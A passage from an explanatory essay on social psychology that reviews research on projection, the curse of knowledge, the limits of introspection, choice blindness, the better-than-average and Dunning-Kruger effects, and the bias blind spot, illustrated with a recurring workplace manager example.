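In a further experiment, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. Students who would have worn it themselves initially gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who would not. The students then learned that one, then three, and finally 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed. After hearing about all 20, the two groups estimated 67 and 52 per cent, still 15 points apart. They should have said 96 and 91 per cent according to Dawes's formula.

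Some of the students may not have believed that 20 people in a row would agree to something so embarrassing. That would explain why all the estimates were low, and part of why the gap lasted. But a comparison group of 97 people estimated the share of blue chips in an urn, and after they had imagined drawing one blue chip, three quarters of them still said 50 per cent, although the formula gives 67. People who give so little weight to a single chip probably don't use the reasoning Dawes described when they estimate what other people would do. Their own choice strongly influences their estimates for some other reason, and when they know nothing else, the result happens to resemble good statistics.

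Projecting their own views onto others may still help people judge them, even when they do it too much. Krueger and Clement had 122 students respond to 40 statements from a personality questionnaire and estimate how many people would agree with each. If the students had given their own answers the right weight, they would have overestimated agreement no more for statements they agreed with than for those they rejected. They overestimated it more for the statements they agreed with, even after a warning about the bias and even when they saw the correct figure after each estimate. But they would have done worse without projecting at all, because their estimates had little other accuracy. The average correlation between estimated and true percentages was 0.07, and it fell to 0.01 when the researchers removed the influence of the students' own answers. Projection helps because most people hold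 mostly common opinions, so someone who assumes that others agree with her will be right more often than not.

Ross and colleagues suggested several reasons why people's own choices might influence their predictions about others so much. People tend to have friends who resemble them, so the examples they can remember come from a biased sample. They may also want their behaviour to seem normal. Finally, they may imagine the situation differently. One student pictures friends laughing at him, another pictures the disappointed experimenter, and each wrongly assumes that everybody else is picturing the same thing. In that case, a student who predicts that others will refuse may be right about how they would respond to the situation he is imagining.

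### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

People know that others can see things differently. *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) argues that people estimate another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting it in steps. Psychologists call this egocentric anchoring and adjustment. People stop at the first estimate that seems plausible, so they usually end up too close to their own view.

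Epley and colleagues tested this with messages that could be sincere or sarcastic. In one, Tom tells a friend that you have to see a comedian to believe how hilarious he is. Some participants had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, but all of them knew that the friend didn't know which was true. They then judged whether the friend would think Tom was being sarcastic. The friend gets the same message in either case, so what participants had read about Tom's opinion should not have affected their answers.

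When participants had to answer within three seconds, those who knew that the event had gone badly expected the listener to hear sarcasm 66 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those who knew it had gone well. Without a time limit, the figures were 50 and 45 per cent, which is not a reliable difference. Hurried participants also took longer to say that the listener would disagree with them (about 1.0 seconds) than to say that the listener would agree (0.8 seconds), as we would expect if moving away from one's own view takes time.

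Effort seems to help as well as time. In a taste test, 61 students drank Coke and Pepsi knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told. Their average estimate was 65 per cent. When the researchers offered a prize for the most accurate guess, it fell to 54 per cent. In an earlier test, only 50 per cent of uninformed tasters had got it right, the rate expected from guessing.

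The idea that people stop at the first plausible answer is harder to test. Epley and colleagues asked some participants to estimate what percentage of readers would think an email from Tom was sincere, and others to give the lowest and highest plausible figures. Participants who knew that Tom was being sarcastic estimated 61 per cent, and the plausible range was 59 to 73. Those who knew that he meant it estimated 78 per cent, and the range was 64 to 78. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range closest to what the participants knew. This fits the theory well, but different people gave the estimates and the ranges, so we don't know where anyone's estimate fell within their own range. Participants in a hurry who knew that Tom was being sarcastic estimated 44 per cent, well below the plausible range, so people under pressure evidently accept answers that they would reject if they thought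 about them.

Van Boven and his colleagues add an earlier step for cases where the observer isn't in the other person's situation. The observer first predicts how she would react in that situation, then adjusts for differences between herself and the other person. The first prediction can also be wrong, as it may have been for the Yale students asked about Milgram's experiment, and adjusting for other people's characters doesn't correct that error.

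### Setting aside what one knows

Private knowledge is especially hard to set aside. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, then a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while someone else tried to name them. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise about half the songs, but listeners recognised three out of 120. A tapper hears the tune in her head as she taps, and finds it difficult to imagine hearing only the knocks.

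The curse of knowledge affects anybody who has to explain something. If a manager asks a new employee for a summary "in the usual format", she may think her instruction is clear because she can picture the format. When he sends the wrong thing, she may conclude that he is careless.

Epley and colleagues produced the same effect with a pop song played backwards. They told some students to listen for the words "It's fun to smoke marijuana", and 88 per cent of these students heard them. None of the students who listened without this hint heard them. The students who got the hint knew it had helped them, but they still thought about half of their fellow students would hear the words without it.

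People overestimate how well others can read their feelings for a similar reason. Thomas Gilovich, Kenneth Savitsky and Victoria Medvec called this the illusion of transparency in 1998. In one of their experiments, participants told lies to a small audience and estimated how many listeners would detect the lies. They expected about half to, but only about a quarter did. A liar is very aware of her own nervousness, and she doesn't allow enough for the fact that others can't feel it, even though she knows this.

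The spotlight effect is the related tendency to overestimate how much others notice about one's appearance and behaviour. In 2000 the same three researchers had students put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, which most of them found embarrassing, and walk into a room where other students were sitting. The wearers thought that nearly half of the others would be able to identify the singer, but only about a quarter could. Students who only watched a recording of the scene guessed much more accurately, so the error seems to come from wearing the shirt oneself rather than from a wrong theory of how observant people are.

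A later version of the experiment gives some direct evidence of adjustment. Epley and colleagues report that 73 per cent of the wearers said they had considered another number before settling on their estimate, and 72 per cent of these, or just over half of all the wearers, had first considered a higher one. The rest may have adjusted without noticing, or reached their estimates in some other way.

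### Differences in inner experience

Differences in inner experience can stay hidden for much longer than the mistake made by Newton's tappers, who could have discovered it by asking the listeners. In 1880 Francis Galton published a survey in which he asked people to think of that morning's breakfast table and describe how bright, sharp and colourful the image was. Some described a scene almost as vivid as the real table, while others saw nothing and had assumed that expressions such as "the mind's eye" were figures of speech.

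In 2006 William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins re-examined Galton's data and found that most of his scientists had reported some mental imagery, although Galton thought that scientists in particular lacked it. The modern scientists they surveyed did too. Galton's finding that imagery varies widely between people has better support. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named the absence of mental images aphantasia, and later surveys suggest that a few per cent of people have little or no visual imagery. Many of them learn only as teenagers or adults that other people literally see pictures.

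The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used Galton's survey in a 2009 essay, "Generalizing From One Example", to illustrate what he called the typical mind fallacy, the assumption that other people's minds work like one's own. His examples include a quarrel with a housemate. Alexander couldn't sleep or work when there was noise, and she told him he was oversensitive. She couldn't bear untidiness, and he told her to relax. Neither realised that the other's discomfort might be as strong as their own.

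Assuming that others are like oneself is a reasonable starting point, so "fallacy" is too harsh a word for it. Someone who sees vivid mental pictures and assumes that a stranger does too will nearly always be right, and someone who sees none has, at first, just as good a reason to assume that nobody does. Evidence, like the nine extra choices in the example above, usually corrects a wrong guess about others. But a person with mental images and a person without them can both talk about "picturing" a beach, so their conversation may never reveal the difference. The housemates did have evidence, because each had repeatedly heard the other complain, but they explained the complaints as a flaw in the other's character. The students who had refused to wear the sandwich board explained someone else's agreement to wear it in the same way.

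### When people use stereotypes instead

People don't use themselves as a model for everyone. *Mind Perception*, Ames and Mason's review of how people work out what others think, describes projection as only one of several methods. People also draw on the situation, facial expressions, what the person does and stereotypes. In one study from the review, Andrew Sagar and Janet Schofield told schoolchildren about ambiguous acts, such as one boy bumping into another in a corridor. Both Black and White children rated the same act as meaner and more threatening when the boy who did it was Black.

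In experiments published in 2004, Daniel Ames found that people who felt similar to the person they were judging relied more on what they themselves would think or want (projection), while those who felt different relied more on what they believed about the person's group (stereotypes). An earlier study by Joachim Krueger and Joanna Zeiger, which Krueger and Clement summarise, had a similar result. Students projected too much when they estimated the opinions of people in general or of their own sex, but not when they estimated those of the other sex.

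This is a sensible policy if the similarity is relevant. The manager's own feelings about working on Saturdays are better evidence about an employee who also has small children than about one who has none. But people may feel similar to someone for reasons unrelated to the question. If the new employee comes from her home town and laughs at the same jokes, she may assume that he shares her attitude to weekend work. If he is twenty years younger and dresses differently, she may rely instead on what she has heard about his generation, even if they feel the same about Saturdays.

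Both methods matter most while the manager knows little about the employee. Ames and Mason report that observers who had seen more of someone's behaviour relied more on that behaviour, and less on facial expressions, to judge the person's intentions. After a few months, the manager can base her prediction on how the employee has responded to earlier requests, if he felt free to refuse them.

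## What do people get wrong about themselves?

When the manager asks herself whether she would mind working on a Saturday, the answer comes from her self-theory, which may be wrong.

### Explaining one's own choices

People can usually say at once why they enjoyed a film. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that these answers rarely come from observing their own thinking. People have general theories about why anyone enjoys a film or takes a job. They name whichever cause seems plausible, so they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

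In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". The researchers expected this pair to make students more likely to say "Tide", an American brand, when they later had to name a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the average share of students who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

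Some of these explanations may have been correct. If 10 per cent would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it didn't need the word pairs. But the students seem to have been guessing. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. For some answers, though, nobody said this, and for another, more than twice as many students said it as the pairs had probably influenced.

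Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

The main evidence that people were using theories comes from observers who only read a description of the word-pair experiment. They tended to expect an effect from the same pairs that participants had named, and both groups were wrong about which pairs had one. If an outsider gives the same explanation as a participant, the participant may have no special source of information either.

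### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively, and that cues about what the experimenters expected could have shaped participants' answers.

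*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) develops a deeper problem that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised in 1978. Most people examined the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before. If all the pairs are identical, she will choose the one on the far right, and she can correctly say that she was judging quality. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

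This explains the choice well, but the shopper was still wrong to think that one pair was better, and she didn't know why it had seemed better. People may often know the reason they acted on without knowing where it came from. A manager can truthfully say that she rejected an applicant because his answers seemed weak. If they seemed weak because she disliked his accent, she could search her thoughts for prejudice and find only a low opinion of his answers.

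A philosopher who commented on Newell and Shanks added that when stockings are identical, people have no good reason for choosing one over another, so any reason they give must be wrong. Judging introspection by such a case would be like judging colour vision in dim light. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which people might be able to observe.

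People describe their reasons much more accurately when they actually had reasons for their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the actual weights from their choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, while 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. When people chose between films, the correlation was 0.57.

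Morris and colleagues also showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned more money for estimating the weights more accurately. The observers' estimates were less accurate than the participants' own. This is good evidence against the claim that people know no more about their reasons than an observer does. But the participants had a list of the features, and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. A manager interviewing an applicant has no such list, and if she made one, she probably wouldn't include his accent.

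### Explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but usually not which individuals were mistaken. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

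Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the rejected woman had, which could not have been the reason for their choice. Others described the woman they had really chosen, for example by praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

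The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists often cited but had not turned into a research programme. The later experiment with reversed political questionnaires used the same idea.

Newer studies suggest that people notice more swaps than they report. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants were more likely to report a swap if the experimenter seemed unreliable. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), participants' pupils widened after a swap whether or not they reported the swap, so they had evidently registered the change in some way. Wider pupils can't show whether participants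 knew what had happened and kept quiet, or only felt that something was odd. If many of them did know, they may have invented reasons out of politeness, which would tell us little about introspection.

People who don't notice that their choice has been swapped don't necessarily forget what they wanted. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, analysed what such participants said. About 62 per cent kept to their original preference, while 20 per cent seemed to have changed it substantially. Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give a false explanation of a choice, but its detection rates don't measure how often they do so in ordinary life.

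### The better-than-average effect

People's mistakes about their abilities are more predictable than their mistakes about causes, because people tend to overrate themselves. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 93 per cent of the American participants thought they drove more skilfully than the median driver in their group, though at most half of the group could be above the median.

In 2020 Ethan Zell and his colleagues combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. On average, people rated themselves higher than they rated an average peer, by 0.78 standard deviations of the difference between the two ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve, about 78 per cent of people consider themselves better than average. The researchers found little sign that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities, and larger among European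 Americans than among East Asians.

Many of those people are right, and sometimes most people are above average. If nine drivers have one accident each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten have done better. But this can't explain Svenson's result, because he asked about the median.

One explanation is that people like to think well of themselves. Another is that they think mainly about their own ability and too little about everyone else's. When Justin Kruger asked students in 1999 about difficult skills such as juggling, they tended to rate themselves below average. Each student knew that he juggled badly but apparently forgot that most other people do too. A wish to think well of themselves would not lead people to underrate their ability, so at least part of the effect probably comes from thinking too little about other people's.

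People also have different information about themselves than others have about them. Pronin (2008), in *How We See Ourselves and How We See Others*, reports that people who think they are considerate seem more considerate to others than people who think they are selfish. But they still rate themselves as more considerate than others rate them. They count their kind intentions, whereas other people mostly see what they do. The manager may remember that she meant to thank her colleague for staying late, while he remembers only that she didn't thank him.

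### Are the least able people the most mistaken?

In 1999 Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who perform worst overestimate themselves most, a pattern that became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. They tested Cornell University students on logic, grammar and the ability to recognise good jokes. In one logic test, the lowest-scoring quarter were on average at the 12th percentile, meaning they did better than about 12 per cent of students, but they put their logical ability at the 68th. The highest-scoring quarter were at the 86th percentile and put themselves at the 74th.

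Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people need the same skills to do well as to recognise that they have done badly. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar can't tell that his sentence breaks it. In a further experiment, they gave some students a short lesson in logic. Those who had scored badly learned more logic from the lesson, but lowered their opinion of their logical ability.

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that the graph could appear even if poor performers were as good as everyone else at judging themselves. They pointed to regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly related, people with an extreme result on one tend to have a less extreme result on the other.

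A simple simulation shows how this works. Imagine a very large number of people whose average skill is 50 points. Each takes a test and guesses her score:

test score = skill + luck

guessed score = skill + misjudgement + 8

Skill, luck and misjudgement vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck and misjudgement average zero. The extra 8 points represent everyone's tendency to think too well of herself. If we divide these people into quarters by test score, the averages are:

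| Quarter | Skill | Test score | Guessed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 41 | 32 | 49 |
| Second | 48 | 45 | 56 |
| Third | 52 | 55 | 60 |
| Highest | 59 | 68 | 67 |

In the simulation, the lowest quarter overestimate their score by 17 points, while the highest underestimate theirs by one. Yet every group overestimates its skill by the same 8 points, and everyone is equally good at judging their own skill. On average, people in the lowest quarter had bad luck on the test, which they couldn't have allowed for in their guesses. The students' guesses in 1999 varied even less from group to group, as we would expect if they knew little about their own logical ability and stayed close to what they thought was a typical answer.

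In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski gave 929 people a reasoning test and asked them to rate their own intelligence. Sorting people into quarters by score produced the familiar graph, but the researchers also used two statistical tests that don't require sorting. If Kruger and Dunning are right that less able people know themselves less well, those people's estimates should be more scattered around the overall trend than those of able people. The relation between estimates and scores should also be weaker at the bottom of the range, so that a graph of it would be curved. They found neither pattern.

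People do overestimate themselves on average, and those with the lowest scores overestimate themselves most. But Gignac and Zajenkowski did not find that less able people also had less insight into their ability. They studied only intelligence, and they thought a smaller effect might exist for some other skills. In 2021 Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths tested several thousand people on logic and grammar. In the model that best fitted their data, poor performers were worse at telling whether each of their answers was right. Kruger and Dunning may therefore have been partly right about the cause, but their graph is poor evidence for it.

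People at every level of ability have only limited insight into their own abilities. When Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 earlier meta-analyses in 2014, the average correlation between people's ratings of their abilities and their measured performance was 0.29. A manager choosing between two applicants therefore learns only a little by asking each how good they are.

### How a self-theory affects other judgements

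In 1977 Hazel Markus proposed that people have self-schemas, or organised beliefs about themselves in the areas that matter to them. She compared women who considered themselves independent, women who considered themselves dependent, and women with no strong view. The independent women were quicker to press a button marked "me" for words such as "individualistic" than for words such as "conforming". They also gave more examples of their own independent behaviour, and tended to reject a false test result indicating that they were easily influenced.

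This isn't necessarily distortion. A woman who has acted independently for years should have more examples to recall, and shouldn't abandon her view of herself because one test contradicts it. But if the examples come to mind easily because of her self-schema, she would be wrong to treat that ease as new evidence for it.

William Swann argued that people also look for confirmation of what they think about themselves, a tendency he called self-verification. In 1992 he, Alan Stein-Seroussi and Brian Giesler let people choose whether to meet someone who had supposedly judged them favourably or unfavourably. People tended to choose the judge who agreed with their opinion of themselves, even when that opinion was poor. Many of those with a poor opinion of themselves explained that they wanted to be with someone who seemed to know them.

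This seems to conflict with the better-than-average effect. A 2010 review by Tracy Kwang and Swann suggests that people can want both praise and confirmation. They generally feel better after praise, whatever they think of themselves, but find a judgement more accurate if it matches their own. If the manager's colleague also considers himself careless, he may enjoy her compliment about a good report and then tell her that he was lucky. She will treat this as evidence that she was right about him.

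People's theories of themselves also influence how they define good qualities. In 1989 Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg found that people rated themselves further above average on vague traits, such as being sophisticated, than on clear ones, such as being punctual. One person can call herself sophisticated because she knows about wine and another because he reads philosophy. People rated themselves less favourably when told which behaviour to consider.

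People then use these definitions to judge others. In 1991 Dunning and his colleagues found that people tended to think a good leader had the strengths they saw in themselves, so ambitious people gave more weight to ambition and friendly people to friendliness. The manager, who has never missed a deadline, may think being careful mostly means being punctual. Another manager, who is proud of spotting errors, might forgive a late report with no mistakes in it. The two could judge the same employee differently even if they agreed about everything he had done.

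### What other people know better

Simine Vazire's 2010 model predicts when a person knows herself better than others do, based on how easily others can observe a trait and how much people want to have it. A person has an advantage when the trait is mostly hidden, because she can notice her own feelings. She loses that advantage when the trait is so desirable that judging herself honestly might hurt.

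Vazire tested the model with 165 students, who rated themselves and received ratings from friends and strangers. She then compared the ratings with the students' results on tests and their behaviour in the laboratory. The main predictions, which the results largely supported, were:

| Trait | Easy for others to observe? | Strongly desirable or undesirable? | Who should judge it best? |
|---|---|---|---|
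| Anxiety | No | No | The person herself |
| Talkativeness | Yes | No | The person and her friends about equally |
| Intelligence | Partly | Yes | Her friends |

The comparison depends on how well behaviour was measured, and a few laboratory tasks can't fully capture how anxious or talkative someone is. Friends can also be too kind, and the model implies only that they judge some traits better than the person does. The manager probably knows better than her staff whether difficult conversations make her nervous. To find out whether her ideas are as clever as she thinks, she should ask someone who has worked with her and has no reason to flatter her.

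### Judging one's future self

People have direct access only to their present feelings. In an experiment that Pronin describes, a researcher who said she was studying disgust asked people to drink a mixture of soy sauce, ketchup and water, and told them that drinking more would help science more. People agreed to drink about two tablespoons when they had to do it straight away, but about half a cup, four times as much, when they were choosing for a future session. They chose the same larger amount for another participant.

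Pronin argues that people give their future disgust as little weight as a stranger's because they can't feel it. Other studies she reviews found that people often picture their past and future selves as an observer would see them. But some participants may simply have preferred to put off something unpleasant, or doubted that the second session would take place, so the equal amounts don't prove that people think about their future selves and strangers in the same way.

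People don't always treat their future selves as strangers when they make plans. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted about 34 days but took about 55. According to Pronin, people are too optimistic about when they will finish their own projects, but not about when others will, because they judge their own by how hard they intend to work instead of how long similar projects have taken. If the manager promises to finish this year's appraisals by April, she should check when she finished last year's, as she would if her colleague had made the promise.

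## Why do people see bias in others but not in themselves?

People who judge their plans by their good intentions often judge their fairness the same way. If a manager suspects that another manager promotes his friends, she looks at whom he has promoted. If someone suspects her of it, she asks herself whether she meant to be fair, and remembers that she did. She may therefore see his bias but miss her own, which is called the bias blind spot.

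### How disagreement comes to look like bias

In the 1990s Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described naive realism, the assumption that one sees things as they are. It consists of three beliefs, which Nautilus' *Are You a Naïve Realist?* (2022) also sets out:

1. I see people and events as they really are.
2. Other people will agree with me if they know the facts, reason well and have open minds.
3. Anyone who still disagrees must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

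The last belief follows logically from the other two, so if it is wrong, at least one of them must be wrong too. If my opinion is true, and everyone who is informed, rational and fair will see the truth, then someone who disagrees with me must lack at least one of those qualities.

A disagreement in which one side really is better informed is a hard case for critics of naive realism. Suppose the manager and her deputy disagree about who caused a late report. She has seen an email from the finance department apologising for sending the figures late, and he has not. She is right, he does lack a fact, and showing him the email may settle the matter.

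Even here, the manager's feeling that she sees the matter clearly isn't evidence that she does, because the deputy feels just as sure without having seen the email. He might also read it and reasonably go on blaming the colleague. He may have had good reason to think the colleague was more likely to be at fault to begin with, or he may know that finance had warned the colleague of the delay a week earlier. If he still disagrees, the manager can't conclude that he is biased until she has ruled these explanations out.

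She should also expect to be wrong in some of their disagreements. Suppose that she is right about 90 per cent of questions with two possible answers, that he is right about 70 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

she is right and he is wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

he is right and she is wrong: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

She will be right in 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79 per cent, of their disagreements. She has good reason to trust her opinion over his, but her confidence should fall from 90 per cent to 79 when he disagrees. If she always puts their disagreements down to his bias, she will miss her own mistake in about one in five of them.

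In a lecture described in *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS), Ross gave one reason why people struggle to see their own bias. People can't regard what they now believe as inaccurate, because if something else seemed more accurate, they would believe that instead. This is true of any single belief, but people can still expect some of their beliefs to be wrong. A manager who is 90 per cent sure of each of a hundred judgements should expect about ten mistakes, even though she can't say which ones.

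In a study by Ross and his colleagues, described in Nautilus, people gave their opinions on issues such as abortion and capital punishment, then read another participant's answers. They thought that people who agreed with them had been guided mainly by facts and reasoning, and that people who disagreed had been swayed by things like wishful thinking and pressure from friends. Judging the two groups somewhat differently is reasonable, since someone with good grounds for an opinion should expect those who reject it to have made a mistake somewhere. But the participants also thought their own opinions came more from reason than from bias, and those who disagreed with them presumably thought the same.

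### One news report, two complaints

In 1985 Robert Vallone, Ross and Mark Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same television news coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut's refugee camps. Pro-Israeli students thought the coverage was biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favour, a pattern known as the hostile media effect. The pro-Israeli students said that 16 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 57 per cent unfavourable, while the pro-Arab students put the figures at 42 and 26 per cent. Each group also expected the coverage to turn neutral viewers against its own side.

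The result can be reconciled with belief-consistent processing, because partisans don't only interpret evidence in favour of their own view, which might be expected to make the news seem supportive. They also compare the news with their own idea of a fair report. Suppose one viewer rates Israel's responsibility at 2 out of 10 and another rates it at 8. Each will think a report that puts it at 5 is wrong by three points in the other side's favour, so both can complain of bias even if they agree about what was broadcast.

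This doesn't explain why the two groups counted the references so differently. They may have noticed different remarks or classified the same ones differently. As with the students who watched the football film, we can't tell which from the counts. On both sides, students who knew more about the conflict saw more bias. They may have known more facts that the report left out. But if each side had mainly learned facts that helped its own case, knowing more would have made the report seem less fair to both.

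### Looking inward for bias

Naive realism explains why people suspect bias in those who disagree with them, but it doesn't fully explain why they fail to find bias when they examine their own judgement. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) attributes this failure to the "introspection illusion", people's misplaced trust in introspection to reveal why they judged as they did.

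A person who wonders whether she is biased searches her thoughts and motives. Most biases work outside awareness, so she finds only the reasons that seemed good to her and concludes that she was fair. She can't search another person's thoughts, so she judges his actions by what she believes about people in general. If he supports a policy that would make him richer, for example, she suspects self-interest.

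Her mistake is to treat an empty search as good evidence. Suppose she starts with even odds that she is biased, and that 95 per cent of biased people and all unbiased people would find no sign of bias in their thoughts. Her odds should change from 1 to:

1 × (0.95 ÷ 1) = 0.95

The probability that she was biased has fallen from 50 to about 49 per cent. If she now feels sure she was fair, she has treated the search as almost certain to find any bias.

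Pronin describes an experiment in which Californians decided how to vote on supposed ballot measures and tended to follow their party's recommendations. They didn't think the party had influenced them, but observers thought it had. The party influenced them indirectly. A voter who knew that the Democrats supported a labour measure, for example, might come to see it as good for workers, and would then remember only that she had voted to help workers.

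In 2007 Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested whether observers judge people differently from how people judge themselves only because observers can't see the other person's thoughts. They gave observers access to the thoughts of the person they were judging, but the blind spot remained. People may lie about their thoughts, and even an honest report of fair intentions is weak evidence against a bias the person isn't aware of. The observers were therefore right to give these reports little weight, and people should give their own introspections no more weight when they judge themselves.

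A difference between how people judge themselves and how they judge others doesn't show which judgement is wrong. In 2000 Nicholas Epley and David Dunning tested this by asking students to predict whether they and their fellow students would buy flowers for charity, then recording how many did. About 83 per cent expected to buy at least one flower, and on average the students expected 56 per cent of the others to do so. Only 43 per cent did. The students overestimated everyone's generosity, but their own by much more. People can also be too cynical about others. In work by Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner, participants overestimated how much a payment would influence other people's willingness to give blood.

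### The original studies and their replications

The term "bias blind spot" comes from Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*. They described eight biases, including the halo effect and self-serving explanations of success and failure, and asked Stanford students how strongly they and other people showed each one. A second group of students also rated three more familiar failings: procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. On a scale from 1 to 9, the averages were:

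| Participants | What they rated | Themselves | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 students | Eight biases | 5.31 | 6.75 (average American) |
| 30 students | Eight biases | 5.05 | 5.85 (average classmate) |
| The same 30 students | Three familiar failings | 5.68 | 5.05 (average classmate) |

In another experiment, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. They then read that most people do this. Of the 79, only 24 per cent said they had rated themselves too highly, while 63 per cent said their ratings were accurate and 13 per cent said they had been too modest. If only about half of the 91 students were really better than average, at least 14 of those who called their ratings accurate or too modest were wrong.

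In the last experiment, one student in each pair received a high score on a test of "social intelligence" and the other received a low score. The scores were invented. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer thought the test was more valid than the low scorer did. These students rated from 1 to 7 how much the score had influenced each person's opinion of the test, and gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57.

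Nearly all of this difference came from students with high scores, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. They may have been partly right that their partners were more biased, because students with low scores had rejected the test more firmly than students with high scores had endorsed it.

Larger studies have since confirmed the main result. In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the surveys in Hong Kong and the United States and found people rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation. But people also claimed fewer of the familiar failings, by about a third of a standard deviation, so FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot* lists the outcome as mixed. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested 1,057 people and found the blind spot for every bias they asked about, averaging 0.40 to 0.45 standard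 deviations.

Mandel and colleagues doubt, however, that the ratings measure a lack of self-knowledge. Participants in these surveys typically read that psychologists have found a bias in people, and then rate how strongly the average person shows it. In that rating they may be repeating what they have just read, which tells them nothing definite about themselves. In the first of Mandel's experiments, 74 per cent of participants placed others above the middle of the scale, while only 50 per cent placed themselves there. Their ratings of themselves also varied more than their ratings of others.

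This probably accounts for part of the effect. But Pronin and colleagues had changed the wording in their later surveys to say that "some people" show each bias, and the difference remained, though smaller. Wording is also a poor explanation for the experiment in pairs, where students judged a particular person whose score and opinion they had seen.

The evidence that introspection causes the blind spot is weaker than the evidence that the blind spot exists. Pronin and Kugler reported that people relied more on introspection when they judged themselves and more on general behaviour when they judged others. Mandel's participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases, though by a smaller margin when they judged themselves. Their reliance on introspection explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in the size of the blind spot. But the researchers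 measured this reliance by asking people how they had reached their judgements, a kind of question that Nisbett and Wilson thought people answer badly.

### Is the blind spot only self-flattery?

Most people rate themselves above average on many good qualities, so perhaps they overrate their objectivity too. Pronin and colleagues compared this explanation with the possibility that people fail to notice some of their own biases. They surveyed 76 travellers at San Francisco airport about a wider range of biases, and other raters judged how undesirable each bias was and how likely people were to notice it in themselves. The travellers claimed to be less prone than others to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, but about equally prone to those they do notice.

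This fits the introspection account. But the biases that people rarely notice also tended to be the ones they find most embarrassing, and undesirability correlated more strongly with the travellers' answers (0.70) than awareness did (0.42). The survey therefore can't separate the two explanations. Pronin and colleagues suggest that they reinforce each other. Someone who often notices herself putting off work may decide that everybody does it and that it is forgivable, while a bias she never notices in herself may still seem like a serious fault in other people.

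Self-flattery alone also does not easily explain why the students in the first survey rated their parents as no more biased than themselves, though a wish to think well of their families might explain it.

The two explanations make different predictions about a person who does not want to flatter herself. The introspection account predicts that she would still overlook most of her biases, because she would search her thoughts honestly and find no sign of them.

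### Intelligence and the feeling of objectivity

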